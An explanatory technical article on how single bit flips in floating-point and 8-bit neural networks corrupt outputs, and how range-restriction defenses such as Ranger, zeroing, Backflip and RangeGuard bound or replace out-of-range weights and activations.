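# Clipping and range restriction of neural network weights and activations against bit flips

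## How one flipped bit produces a huge value

Range restriction is a family of methods that protect neural networks from hardware errors called bit flips by keeping the numbers inside a network within set bounds. The best-known method is clipping, which cuts an oversized value back to the bound. A computer stores every number as a row of binary digits, or bits, and a bit flip changes one of them from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Flips can come from soft errors, which are random, temporary faults that leave the chip undamaged, such as those caused by particle strikes. Attackers can also cause flips on purpose. Most flips in a neural network have no visible effect, but a few turn a small number into one 38 digits long and make the network's output worthless.

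The failure usually triggers no error signal, so engineers call it silent data corruption (SDC). In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) show a soft error causing an image classifier, of the kind a self-driving car might use, to mistake a truck for a bird.

Many memories have error-correcting codes, which are extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeGuard* that graphics processors use 16 check bits for each block of 256 bits. These can typically repair one flipped bit or one group of eight, but a single defective driver circuit in the memory can corrupt 32 bits at once. While Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 processors for 54 days, uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the work 72 times.

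### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, and adds up the products. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed during inference, when the network runs on new inputs.

Each sum then passes through an activation function. The most common one in image networks is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results are the layer's activations, which are the next layer's input. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

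ReLU has a floor but no ceiling. If a sum comes out at 10³⁷, ReLU passes 10³⁷ on.

### What a flip does to 0.05

How far a flip moves a number depends on the format. In 32-bit floating point (FP32), a number takes up one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, which work like scientific notation in base two:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent field − 127) × 1.fraction

In 32-bit floating point, a weight of 0.05 is stored as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. The exponent field holds the exponent plus 127, which here is 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping only the leading bit of that field, which is worth 128, changes the field to 11111010, or 250. The exponent is then 250 − 127 = 123, so the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

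Here is what the same weight becomes for a flip in each of its more important bits:

| Bit that flips | Direction | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.05 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | 0 to 1 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 1 to 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent bit worth 32 | 1 to 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Exponent bit worth 16 | 1 to 0 | 0.00000076 |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 1 to 0 | 0.0002 |
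| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Exponent bit worth 2 | 1 to 0 | 0.0125 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Leading fraction bit | 1 to 0 | 0.034 |

Only one row shows a huge error. Ko and colleagues give the general rule. A flip in the sign bit causes an error of exactly twice the number's size, and a flip in the fraction causes an error of at most half its size. A flip in an exponent bit worth k multiplies the number by 2 to the power k if the bit goes from 0 to 1, and divides it by the same factor if the bit goes from 1 to 0. Division moves the number toward zero, so the error is never larger than the number itself. Multiplication has no such limit, and a 0-to-1 flip in the exponent bit worth 128 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸.

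BF16 (bfloat16), a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps the eight exponent bits of FP32 and cuts the fraction to seven bits. This halves the memory, but flipping the top exponent bit still turns a weight of 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits. Its top exponent bit is worth 16, so the same flip multiplies a weight of 0.05 by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and gives about 3,277. That is still far too large for a weight, but it is about 33 orders of magnitude smaller than the same weight would become in BF16.

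Fixed-point formats have no exponent. They use some bits for the whole-number part and the rest for the fraction, and this split determines how much a flipped bit can change the value. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit versions. One had 21 whole-number bits, the highest worth about a million, and the other had five, the highest worth 16. In CaffeNet, an early image classifier, flips in the 30th bit corrupted the answer 26.65% of the time with the wide-range version and 0.22% of the time with the narrow one. They advised designers to choose a format with just enough range for the network, because unused range allows larger errors.

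With eight-bit integers (INT8), a flipped bit in a stored weight can't push it far outside its layer's normal range. Each layer has a scale factor, and a weight is the stored integer times that factor. If a layer's weights span ±0.5, the scale factor is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.05 is stored as the integer 13. In two's complement, the usual way to store signed integers, the top bit counts as −128. If it flips, 13 becomes −115 and the weight becomes −0.45. The change of about 0.5 is a large error for that weight, but the new value is still within the layer's range.

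Two parts of an INT8 network lack this protection. The first is the scale factor, usually a floating-point number that the whole layer shares. A flip in its exponent could rescale every weight in the layer at once, but an accidental flip is very unlikely to hit it because each layer has only one. The second is the sum of the products, which hardware tends to store as a 32-bit integer. Flipping one of its high bits can change the sum by hundreds of millions of steps.

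### Why trained weights are exposed

The top exponent bit of an FP32 or BF16 number is 1 only if the exponent field holds 128 or more, which means the number has a magnitude of at least 2. Trained weights are almost always smaller than that, because a layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products and the weights have to be small for the sum to stay moderate. The top exponent bit is therefore 0 in practically every weight, and it is the one bit whose flip from 0 to 1 is disastrous.

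*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) tallied the bits of the convolutional weights in three image classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet). The top exponent bit was always 0, and the next three were almost always 1. An exponent field that starts with 0111 covers magnitudes from about 0.00003 up to 2, where nearly all the weights lie. Flipping one of those three 1s to 0 can only shrink the weight.

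Measurements of accuracy fit this pattern. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers. They counted a weight as vulnerable if a single flip in it made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In the five networks for which they give the direction of the flip, every such flip went from 0 to 1. AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, had 1,185,964 of these flips.

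About half of all weights were vulnerable, between 40% and 51% in 18 of the 19 networks. The top exponent bit is 0 in nearly all weights, so flipping it can make nearly any weight huge. But a huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero, so the damage usually comes from positive weights, whose huge positive sums pass through. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in one small network with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

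### How the error spreads

A huge weight does harm only if its effect reaches the output. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, explain why it tends to. Most operations in a network are monotone, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output (or, for a decreasing function, never a larger one). Multiplication by a weight also preserves the order of error sizes, so if one error is larger than another going in, it is at least as large coming out. To change the final answer, an error therefore generally has to be large where it starts.

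When the weight that became 1.7 × 10³⁷ is multiplied by an ordinary positive input, the neuron's sum is about as large, and its other terms are negligible. The sum is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. In the next layer, weights of around 0.05 multiply it and give many neurons values of around 10³⁶, some positive and some negative. ReLU sets the negative values to zero and keeps the rest. By the last layer, the scores depend on the path the error took through the network and hardly at all on the picture.

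If several such values add up, the total can exceed what the format can hold. The hardware then records infinity, and further arithmetic on infinities can yield NaN (not a number). Software can easily check for both, so this outcome is less dangerous than a finite wrong number. Geissler and colleagues also found it to be rare, occurring in fewer than 1% of their single-flip tests.

Most small errors disappear as they pass through the network. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, discards many of them, and ReLU removes others. Li and colleagues found that in AlexNet with 16-bit floats, these two steps removed an average of 84% of faults before the last layer. The faults that reached it seldom changed the ranking of the labels. The size of an error mattered more than the number of values it had changed. But max pooling keeps a spike, because the spike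 is the largest value in its patch.

Some layers also shrink large errors. AlexNet and CaffeNet apply local response normalization after each of their first two layers, which scales every activation according to its neighbors, and Li and colleagues measured very low rates of silent data corruption (SDC) there. Hong and colleagues found almost no benefit from batch normalization, which later networks use more widely. During inference, batch normalization applies averages stored from training, so unlike local response normalization, it does not adapt to a sudden spike.

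The strongest evidence for range restriction comes from where corrupted values fall. In AlexNet, Li and colleagues found that 80% of the erroneous values that led to a wrong answer lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with under 10% of those that were harmless. For single flips in the weights of ResNet-50, Geissler and colleagues found that the answer was wrong 98% of the time when some activation left its normal range, but only about 5 times in 100,000 when none did. In floating-point image classifiers, then, the faults that push values out of range are nearly the same ones that cause wrong answers. This does not hold for 8-bit weights, where a flip leaves a plausible value.

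### Weight faults and activation faults

A weight fault is a flip in a stored weight, and it affects every input until the computer reloads the weights from a clean copy. An activation fault is a flip in an intermediate result, which the next inference overwrites. To reflect this difference, Geissler and colleagues ran 1,000 images through the network with each weight fault in place but drew a new activation fault for every image.

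A single random bit flip in ResNet-50 caused a wrong answer 1.8% of the time when it hit a weight and 1.3% of the time when it hit an activation. The top exponent bit accounted for 99.8% of the wrong answers from weight faults and 96.1% of those from activation faults. Activations vary with the input and have a wider range than weights, so flips in their other exponent bits and sign bit occasionally cause wrong answers too.

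Chips built for neural networks keep weights and activations in small local memories and read them many times, so a flip there can affect many calculations within one inference. Li and colleagues estimated that on one such chip, Eyeriss, the memory holding the weights would cause nearly 1,000 times as many failures as the arithmetic circuits when running a classifier called NiN. That memory is larger than the arithmetic circuits' storage, and the chip reuses its contents.

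In a language model, a weight fault disturbs every later step. An activation fault lasts only one pass, but its effects can persist because the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and reads its own output back in. If the fault alters a token or the stored context, everything the model writes afterwards builds on the mistake. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) injected single bit flips into three language models. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, average accuracy fell from 42.43% to 40.18% when an activation fault struck while the model was reading the prompt, and to 38.23% when a weight fault struck at the same stage.

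The order could reverse on multiple-choice questions, where the first token of the reply is often the whole answer. An activation fault while the model generated that token lowered accuracy more than a weight fault did. On ARC, a set of school science questions, average accuracy fell from 76.31% to 73.41% with an activation fault and to 75.82% with a weight fault.

### From a fault rate to a number of flips

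Researchers often test many flips at once. They set a fault rate, which is the probability that any given bit flips, and flip bits at random at that rate. Published rates are small, but networks have so many bits that even a small rate can cause hundreds of flips. A network with 15 million 32-bit weights has 480 million bits, so a fault rate of 10⁻⁶ means about 480 flips. The version of VGG16 that Hong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 is about this size, with 14.7 million weights.

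One bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, so about 15 of the 480 flips will land on one. If roughly half of the weights are vulnerable, around seven of those flips could each damage the network alone. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, there are about five flips, and only about one run in seven includes a flip in a top exponent bit.

At low fault rates, most runs keep close to normal accuracy and a few lose much of it, so the mean describes neither group. *FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) tested an unprotected AlexNet that normally reached 72.8% accuracy. At a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, its worst run scored 13.66%. A paper that reports only means at such rates omits the worst-case results, which a safety engineer needs most.

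The conversion also affects comparisons between models. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into the weights and activations of ResNet-50 and two Llama language models, all in BF16. ResNet-50 kept its accuracy up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, but some runs collapsed at 10⁻⁸. Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy at 10⁻¹⁰ and was at chance level by 10⁻⁹. They conclude that language models can be much more fragile, and suggest that the transformer design amplifies and preserves outliers.

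Some of that gap comes from model size, though. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights and ResNet-50 about 26 million, so the same fault rate causes about 300 times as many flips in Llama's weights. Llama receives about 13 weight flips at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, and ResNet-50 receives about four at 10⁻⁸. Per weight flip, Llama does not look more fragile. This estimate leaves out the activations, which Ko and colleagues also corrupted, so it cannot settle which model is more fragile. It does show that fault rate is a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes.

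In their test on single bit positions, flipping only the top exponent bit in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B at a rate of 10⁻¹¹ produced about 1.5 flips per run, and 10 of 100 runs fell to near-guessing. At a tenth of that rate, 1 of 100 runs did. Both results are consistent with about one in 15 such flips reducing the model to near-guessing.

Experiments at error rates of 10⁻⁶ are stress tests and do not represent healthy hardware. Ko and colleagues cite a Huawei survey that found an average of 35 errors per device per month in one error-prone type of memory. Even if each device held only one gigabyte, that would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹ errors per bit per month.

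### Random flips and chosen flips

An attacker can also flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that cells in a neighboring row lose their charge and flip. Hong and colleagues simulated such attacks with data on 12 real memory configurations. An attacker who could steer the flip to a chosen place had to hammer between 4 and 4,679 rows to find a usable spot, which takes seconds to minutes. An attacker without that control still damaged VGG16 in an average of 15.6 out of 25 attempts.

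Those were floating-point networks, where flipping the right bit of almost any positive weight is enough for a successful attack. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) considered such networks too easy a target, so they attacked 8-bit networks in *Bit-Flip Attack*. Their method calculates how sensitive the network's error is to each bit in a layer. It tries the most promising flip in each layer separately, keeps the one that does the most harm, and repeats the process. The attacker needs the weights and a small batch of inputs, but no training data.

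Thirteen flips among 93 million bits reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is chance level for the benchmark's 1,000 classes. One hundred random flips in the same network lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The 8-bit format cannot represent an enormous weight, so the harm came from where the 13 flips were. In a separate test on VGG16, 20 chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at about 85%, because an early disturbance has more layers in which to grow.

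More recent results show that random flips in 8-bit networks are not always mild. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that random flips occasionally caused a collapse in an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model. An occasional collapse is unsurprising at the fault rate used, 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is some 300 times the rate in the ResNet-18 test and equivalent to up to 300,000 flips. But when the flips were replayed one by one, a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse in some cases. According to *TFL* (2026), a deliberate attack called SBFA also needs only one chosen flip to severely compromise models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

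### From spotting spikes to restricting ranges

In the studies that Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) collect in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective on their own work, between about 0.1% and 1.6% of injected faults changed the output of an image network. They recall that before 2017 many engineers assumed neural networks would tolerate soft errors, which was not far wrong on average. But even these rates can be too high for a car that must meet a limit of ten failures per billion hours.

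One remedy, from 2017, was a detector for value spikes. Each layer's allowed range ran from the smallest to the largest activation seen on representative inputs, widened by 10%. While the network ran, a separate processor checked each layer's output and raised an alarm if a value fell outside that range. Across 180,000 injected faults, the detector caught 92.5% of those that corrupted the network's answer.

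They also reported 90.21% precision, but they defined it unusually, as one minus the share of all injected faults that were harmless but flagged. Nearly a tenth of all injected faults therefore set off a false alarm. Where only a few percent of faults do harm, false alarms may well have outnumbered real ones, and each alarm requires running the network again.

In 2019, Hong and colleagues tried to protect networks against bit flips in stored weights by replacing ReLU with functions that have a maximum output. They tested Tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1, and ReLU6, whose output never exceeds 6. In a small network for handwritten digits, trained from scratch with the new function, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 50.2% to 2.3% with Tanh and 1.4% with ReLU6.

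Putting ReLU6 into an already trained AlexNet reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 47.34% to 2.8%, but it also reduced accuracy from 56.52% to 39.80%, because many of the network's normal activations exceed 6. Hong and colleagues then set each layer's ceiling at the largest activation they had observed there. This restored AlexNet's full accuracy and left 5.32% of its weights vulnerable. The same change left 12.14% vulnerable in VGG16. The final layer remained vulnerable because it has no ReLU to replace.

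The early experiments used small image classifiers, and neither the detector nor the borrowed activation functions fully solved the problem. Purpose-built methods followed between 2019 and 2021. Hoang and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each layer in FT-ClipAct, and Chen and colleagues corrected out-of-range values immediately with Ranger. Other researchers worked on the stored weights, using weight reconstruction to recompute them at inference and limit or spread the error from a flip. By 2021, Geissler and colleagues were comparing several replacements for an out-of-range value as part of a safety argument for cars.

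## Placing the bounds and replacing out-of-range activations

A bound corrects only the errors that pass through it, so its position in the network matters as much as its value. *Ranger* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) places bounds in a trained network by adding range checks between the existing operations, without changing the weights.

### Ranger's placement, step by step

The procedure needs a lower and an upper bound for each activation function. Tanh has natural bounds of −1 and 1. ReLU has no ceiling, so Chen and colleagues ran a sample of the training data through the network and took the largest value they saw in each layer. A program then goes through the network's operations from first to last and does the following:

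1. At each activation function, it adds a check that cuts any value above the upper bound back to that bound, and raises any value below the lower bound to the lower one.
2. If the next operation is max pooling, average pooling or a reshape, it puts the same two bounds on that operation's output.
3. If the next operation is a concatenation, which joins the outputs of two activation functions, it uses the smaller of their two lower bounds and the larger of their two upper bounds.

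The same bounds apply after these operations because none of them can make a value larger. Max pooling outputs one of its inputs, an average never exceeds its largest input, and reshaping and concatenation only rearrange values. But a convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, over the image and adds up the products, and that sum can be far larger than any input. Its output therefore has no bound until it reaches the next activation function.

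An example shows why the extra checks are necessary. Suppose a network applies a ReLU with an upper bound of 10, then max pooling, a convolution, and a second ReLU with an upper bound of 1,000. The inputs are 1 and 2, so max pooling gives 2. Every filter in the convolution copies its input, so every final output should also be 2.

Now suppose a bit worth 1,024 flips in the pooling result, changing 2 to 1,026. The first ReLU's check has already run, so it can't catch the error. The convolution copies 1,026 into all of its outputs, and the second ReLU reduces each one to 1,000. If the pooling layer also has a bound of 10, the 1,026 becomes 10 before the convolution copies it, and each output is off by 8 instead of 998.

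Chen and colleagues also compared Ranger with the older defense of replacing ReLU with Tanh. In two networks that steer a car, they counted how often a single bit flip changed the steering angle by more than 120 degrees. This happened in 4.76% to 9.48% of tests with Tanh and in 0% to 0.27% with Ranger. Tanh limits only the values that pass through it, so a fault in a later operation spreads unrestricted until the next Tanh.

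Ranger does not bound the last layer, because that layer's values are the network's output. If a fault gives the wrong label a very large score, lowering the score to the highest normal value will usually still leave that label ranked first. Chen and colleagues tried bounding this layer and found it did not help. In VGG16, the last layer holds only 0.0047% of the values that a fault could hit, so they suggest protecting it by duplication, computing it twice and comparing the results.

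### How well Ranger worked

The tests covered six image classifiers (LeNet, AlexNet, VGG11, VGG16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet) and two steering networks (Nvidia's Dave and Comma.ai's). Chen and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so flips occur only in the processor's arithmetic circuits and the registers that feed them. In each trial they flipped one random bit in the output of one operation. They ran 3,000 or 5,000 trials per network, but on only ten inputs each, all of which the network handled correctly when no bit was flipped. They stored numbers in a 32-bit fixed-point format, where flipping a given bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so these tests produced no values as large as 10³⁷.

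In the six classifiers, Ranger reduced the average rate of silent data corruption (SDC) from 14.92% to 0.44%. In LeNet, the rate fell from about 20% to zero. None of the eight networks lost accuracy on clean inputs.

A steering network outputs an angle rather than a label, so Chen and colleagues counted a run as SDC if the angle was off by more than a set limit, and they tested limits of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees. The rate for the Comma.ai network fell from 24.98% to 0.49%, but Dave's only fell from 20.42% to 7.35%. Dave improved less because it takes the arctangent of its last number to get an angle in radians. The arctangent is steep near zero, so changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

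Ranger always leaves a moderate error, which the rest of the network must absorb. The last step of Dave, a steering network, magnifies such errors. Chen and colleagues trained a new version of Dave that outputs degrees directly. It was more accurate and easier to protect, and the average SDC rate of the two steering networks with Ranger fell to 2.49%. A designer who plans to use range restriction should therefore check whether the network's final step magnifies moderate errors.

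Chen and colleagues also tried two to five flips in the same inference. Without protection, SDC rates reached 47.55% and 58.38% in two sets of tests, and Ranger cut them to 0.87% and 6.97%.

### Five ways to replace an out-of-range value

Ranger replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest bound, which is called saturation. But a value of 10³⁷ was almost certainly not near the bound before the bit flip, so saturation usually gives the wrong number. Geissler and colleagues kept Ranger's placement of the bounds and compared saturation with four other replacement rules.

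Two of the rules, rescaling and averaging, use the layout of a convolutional layer. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, which records how strongly one visual feature, such as a vertical edge, appears at each place in the image. In the table, x is the value, and L and U are the lower and upper bounds.

| Rule | Name in the study | What replaces x when x is above U |
|---|---|---|
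| Saturation | Ranger | U |
| Zeroing | Clipper | 0 |
| Rescaling | FmapRescale | L + (x − min) × (U − L) / (max − min), where min and max are the smallest and largest values in the feature map |
| Guessing the flipped bit | Backflip | 0 if x is above 2⁶⁴ × U; 2 if x is between 2U and 2⁶⁴ × U; U if x is between U and 2U |
| Averaging | FmapAvg | The average, at the same position, of all feature maps in the layer with no out-of-range value |

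For a value below the lower bound L, zeroing again gives 0, averaging gives the average, and the other three rules give L. In the three ImageNet classifiers that Geissler and colleagues tested, every lower bound was zero.

Hoang and colleagues introduced zeroing by building it into the activation function, so that f(x) = x if x lies between 0 and the threshold, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. They took the idea from pruning, which permanently removes parts of a trained network, and from dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Networks tolerate both well, so setting a faulty activation to zero should do less harm than keeping its wrong value.

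Rescaling is meant to preserve the pattern in a damaged feature map. Suppose the upper bound U is 45 and a fault has stretched a map's values to a range of 0 to 9,000. Saturation turns both 3,000 and 9,000 into 45, which erases the difference between them, while rescaling turns them into 15 and 45. If the map contains only one spike, that spike is the map's maximum, so rescaling sets it to U, just as saturation would.

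Backflip infers which bit probably flipped from the size of the value. A flip in the second-highest exponent bit changes the exponent by 64, so it can multiply a number by at most 2⁶⁴. A normal activation is at most U, so anything above 2⁶⁴ × U must come from a flip in the top exponent bit. That bit was 0 before the flip, which means the original number was below 2, and Backflip sets the activation to 0 to be safe.

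Between 2U and 2⁶⁴ × U, there are two possibilities. Either the top bit flipped in a very small number, or a lower exponent bit flipped in a number that was already at least 2. Backflip settles on 2. Just above U, the likeliest cause is a minor flip in a number that was already large, so it returns U. With an upper bound of 45:

- 0.05 becomes 1.7 × 10³⁷ if its top exponent bit flips, and Backflip replaces it with 0.
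- 5 becomes 1,280 if its exponent bit worth 8 flips, and Backflip replaces it with 2.
- 40 becomes 56 if its leading fraction bit flips, and Backflip replaces it with 45.

Strictly, this logic applies only to a flip in the activation itself. When a flip makes a weight huge, the activation is a sum of products, one of which includes that weight. Geissler and colleagues argue that the rule still gives a representative result as long as the layer's inputs are on the order of 1.

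Averaging relies on redundancy between filters. Several filters in a layer often respond to similar features, so the undamaged maps roughly approximate the original values of the damaged one. If every map in the layer contains an out-of-range value, the rule uses zero instead.

### Weight faults and activation faults need different rules

Geissler and colleagues tested the five rules on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, using 1,000 ImageNet images and 32-bit floating-point numbers. They tried 500 sets of weight faults, each on all 1,000 images, and 100,000 sets of activation faults, each on a single image. Each set contained either one or ten bit flips. They flipped only sign and exponent bits because flips in the fraction had never changed an answer. This choice made their SDC rates about four times as high as flipping random bits would have. With ten flips and no protection, weight faults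 corrupted the answers for at least 50% of images, and activation faults did so for at least 32%.

| Rule | Weight faults | Activation faults |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | SDC about 1% or less | SDC under 0.5% |
| Guessing the flipped bit | SDC about 1% or less | SDC under 0.5% |
| Averaging | SDC about 1% or less | Weaker, especially with ten flips |
| Saturation | Much weaker, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet | Very effective, except in AlexNet |
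| Rescaling | Better than saturation, worse than the other three | Weakest of the five |

The three best rules cut the SDC rate more than 50-fold for weight faults. Zeroing and Backflip cut it more than 38-fold for activation faults.

Saturation does much worse on weight faults because a convolution applies each weight across the whole image, so one huge weight can push nearly every position in a feature map out of range. Saturation then sets those positions to the largest value the layer normally produces, as if the filter had detected its feature everywhere at full strength. Zeroing sets them to zero, so the next layer loses one feature. An activation fault starts as one wrong value in one map, and a single value at the upper bound disrupts later layers much less.

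In *FitAct*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) found the same ranking when they flipped random bits in the stored parameters of image classifiers that used a different number format, 32-bit fixed point. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy began to drop substantially at fault rates above 10⁻⁷ with saturation and above 10⁻⁶ with zeroing. They give the same explanation, that saturation replaces an out-of-range activation with a large positive number, which then propagates through the network.

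Networks can still lose much of their accuracy when out-of-range activations are zeroed. At a fault rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, VGG16 with zeroing fell to 61.63% accuracy and ResNet50 to 52.47%, both from fault-free levels above 93%. Hoang and colleagues had reported a smaller loss at a lower rate. With 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the weight bits flipped, their AlexNet averaged 69.36% with zeroing and 51.16% without, compared with 72.8% with no faults.

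### Why Ranger's designers rejected zeroing

Chen and colleagues, however, considered zeroing and rejected it because they were worried about fault-free values that cross a bound. In VGG16, 5 of 50,000 images produced such values without any fault. When they tried zeroing on five such images, apparently the same ones, three were misclassified. They explain that a zero can produce more zeros in later multiplications. Saturation did not lower the network's accuracy.

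Both findings follow from how far each rule's replacement value is from the true value. If a faulty activation's true value is v, between 0 and U, saturation leaves an error of U − v and zeroing leaves an error of v. Zeroing therefore leaves the smaller error whenever v is less than half of U. Most activations are in that range, because U is the largest value that the layer produced over many thousands of images and ReLU sets many activations to zero.

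For a healthy value just above the bound, saturation introduces less error than zeroing. If U is 45 and the true value is 46, saturation changes it by 1, while zeroing changes it by 46. Zeroing also removes one of the layer's largest activations, which the network's output probably depended on.

Geissler and colleagues saw no such harm, but they were unlikely to see it with only 1,000 test images. They checked that none of these images crossed a bound when there was no fault, so zeroing could not reduce accuracy on them. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured, one image in 10,000, a set of 1,000 images would contain a crossing only about one time in ten.

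The better rule therefore depends on which faults are likely. Zeroing causes three wrong answers in 50,000 images, an error rate of 0.006%, even if the hardware never fails. If each activation fault spoils at most one answer, faults would have to affect at least one inference in about 17,000 before zeroing could prevent as many errors as it causes. Soft errors in working hardware are much rarer than that, so saturation was a sensible choice for the faults that Ranger was meant to handle.

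A weight fault can spoil every answer until the computer reloads the weights. One such fault could easily do more damage than years of healthy activations crossing the bounds, and in that case zeroing or Backflip is clearly the better choice. The 0.006% figure comes from three images on one network, so it is only a rough guide. A designer can reduce it by setting the bounds slightly above the largest observed value, but this lets slightly larger errors through.

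Chen and colleagues also tried replacing out-of-range values with a random number between 0 and the bound. In a test with 1,000 faults, accuracy stayed the same. They still preferred saturation for safety-critical systems because it always gives the same result for the same input.

### Remembering the original range

With all of these rules, the true value is already lost when the check runs. To work around this, Ko and colleagues' RangeGuard keeps a protected record of roughly how large each stored number was.

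When the memory controller writes a number, it gives the number a label of a few bits that identifies which of a few ranges it falls in. It computes error-correcting check bits for the labels rather than the numbers, and stores only the data and the check bits. When it reads the data back, it recomputes the labels. If a bit flip has moved a number into another range, the new label doesn't match the check bits. The controller then recovers the original label and replaces the number with a typical value from the original range.

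One example table replaces damaged values according to their original magnitude. It returns 0.5 for magnitudes below 2, 2 for those from 2 to 4, 4 for those from 4 to 8, and 8 for anything larger. A weight of 0.05 corrupted to 10³⁷ would become 0.5, which is ten times too large but still an ordinary number. A damaged 5 would become 4, whereas saturation might give 45 and zeroing would give 0.

Labels need far less protection than full numbers, so the 16 check bits in each block of graphics memory are enough to repair two 32-bit numbers, even if all 64 of their bits are wrong. RangeGuard needs a new memory controller, whereas Ranger is a software change. RangeGuard also can't repair errors from the arithmetic circuits, because those numbers are already wrong when the controller first labels them. A network that has to survive both memory and arithmetic faults would still need bounds on its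 activations.

### Which mistakes remain

An SDC rate counts all wrong answers equally, but mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is less dangerous than not seeing the pedestrian. Geissler and colleagues studied this difference with a ResNet-50 they had retrained on traffic-camera pictures in 11 classes, such as pedestrian, bike, car and background. They used 1,100 pictures that the network classified correctly when it had no faults.

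They sorted the classes into three groups: vulnerable road users, other road users, and background. A mistake counted as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example from pedestrian to car or from car to background. Mistakes within a group or toward a more vulnerable one counted as harmless, since they would normally make a vehicle behave the same or more cautiously. This scale is crude, because a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can also cause an accident.

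Weight faults most often made the network mislabel other classes as "car", the class with the most training pictures, and most of these mistakes were not critical. Activation faults most often made it mislabel objects as "background", which is always a critical mistake. In the unprotected network, at most about 41% of the wrong answers from weight faults were critical, compared with up to about 78% of those from activation faults.

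Range restriction reduced critical and harmless mistakes in about the same proportion. The most common critical mistake after a weight fault was mistaking a pedestrian for a car, and zeroing and Backflip prevented more than 99% of these cases. After activation faults, the most common critical mistakes were mistaking pedestrians or cars for background, and the two methods prevented more than 91% of these. So the SDCs that remained in this test were few and not disproportionately critical. The test covered only one network and one set of images, so a safety engineer would have to repeat it for another application.

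### Out-of-range values as an alarm

A check that replaces an out-of-range value can also record the replacement. How useful that record is depends on how often out-of-range values coincide with wrong answers. Geissler and colleagues measured this by injecting one random flip per image and recording out-of-range values without correcting them. They measured precision, the share of out-of-range events that came with a wrong answer, and recall, the share of wrong answers that came with an out-of-range event. They counted runs that ended in infinity or NaN separately.

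| Network | Weight faults: precision | Weight faults: recall | Activation faults: precision | Activation faults: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 82.0% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 98.9% | 91.3% | 99.4% |

The check caught almost every wrong answer. Precision was lower for activation faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet, because flips in the lower exponent bits often pushed a value past its bound without changing the answer. Normal activations in these two networks are large, with upper bounds of up to 360 in VGG-16 and 170 in AlexNet, so a smaller jump is enough to cross the bound. Flips in the top exponent bit also caused only 39.7% of the wrong answers from activation faults in VGG-16 and 24.5% in AlexNet, compared with 96.1% in ResNet-50.

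In real use, the precision would be far lower than in the table, because every image in the experiment had a fault and real faults are rare. Suppose that one inference in a million has a fault and that 2% of faults push a value out of range, the rate for activation faults in VGG-16. If one healthy image in 10,000 also crosses a bound, there will be about 5,000 false alarms for every real one. A car should not stop for a single alarm of this kind, because the out-of-range value has already been replaced.

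A range check may not stop infinity or NaN, so software has to check for these values separately. Under the usual floating-point standard, x > U is false when x is NaN, so a check for values above U lets NaN through.

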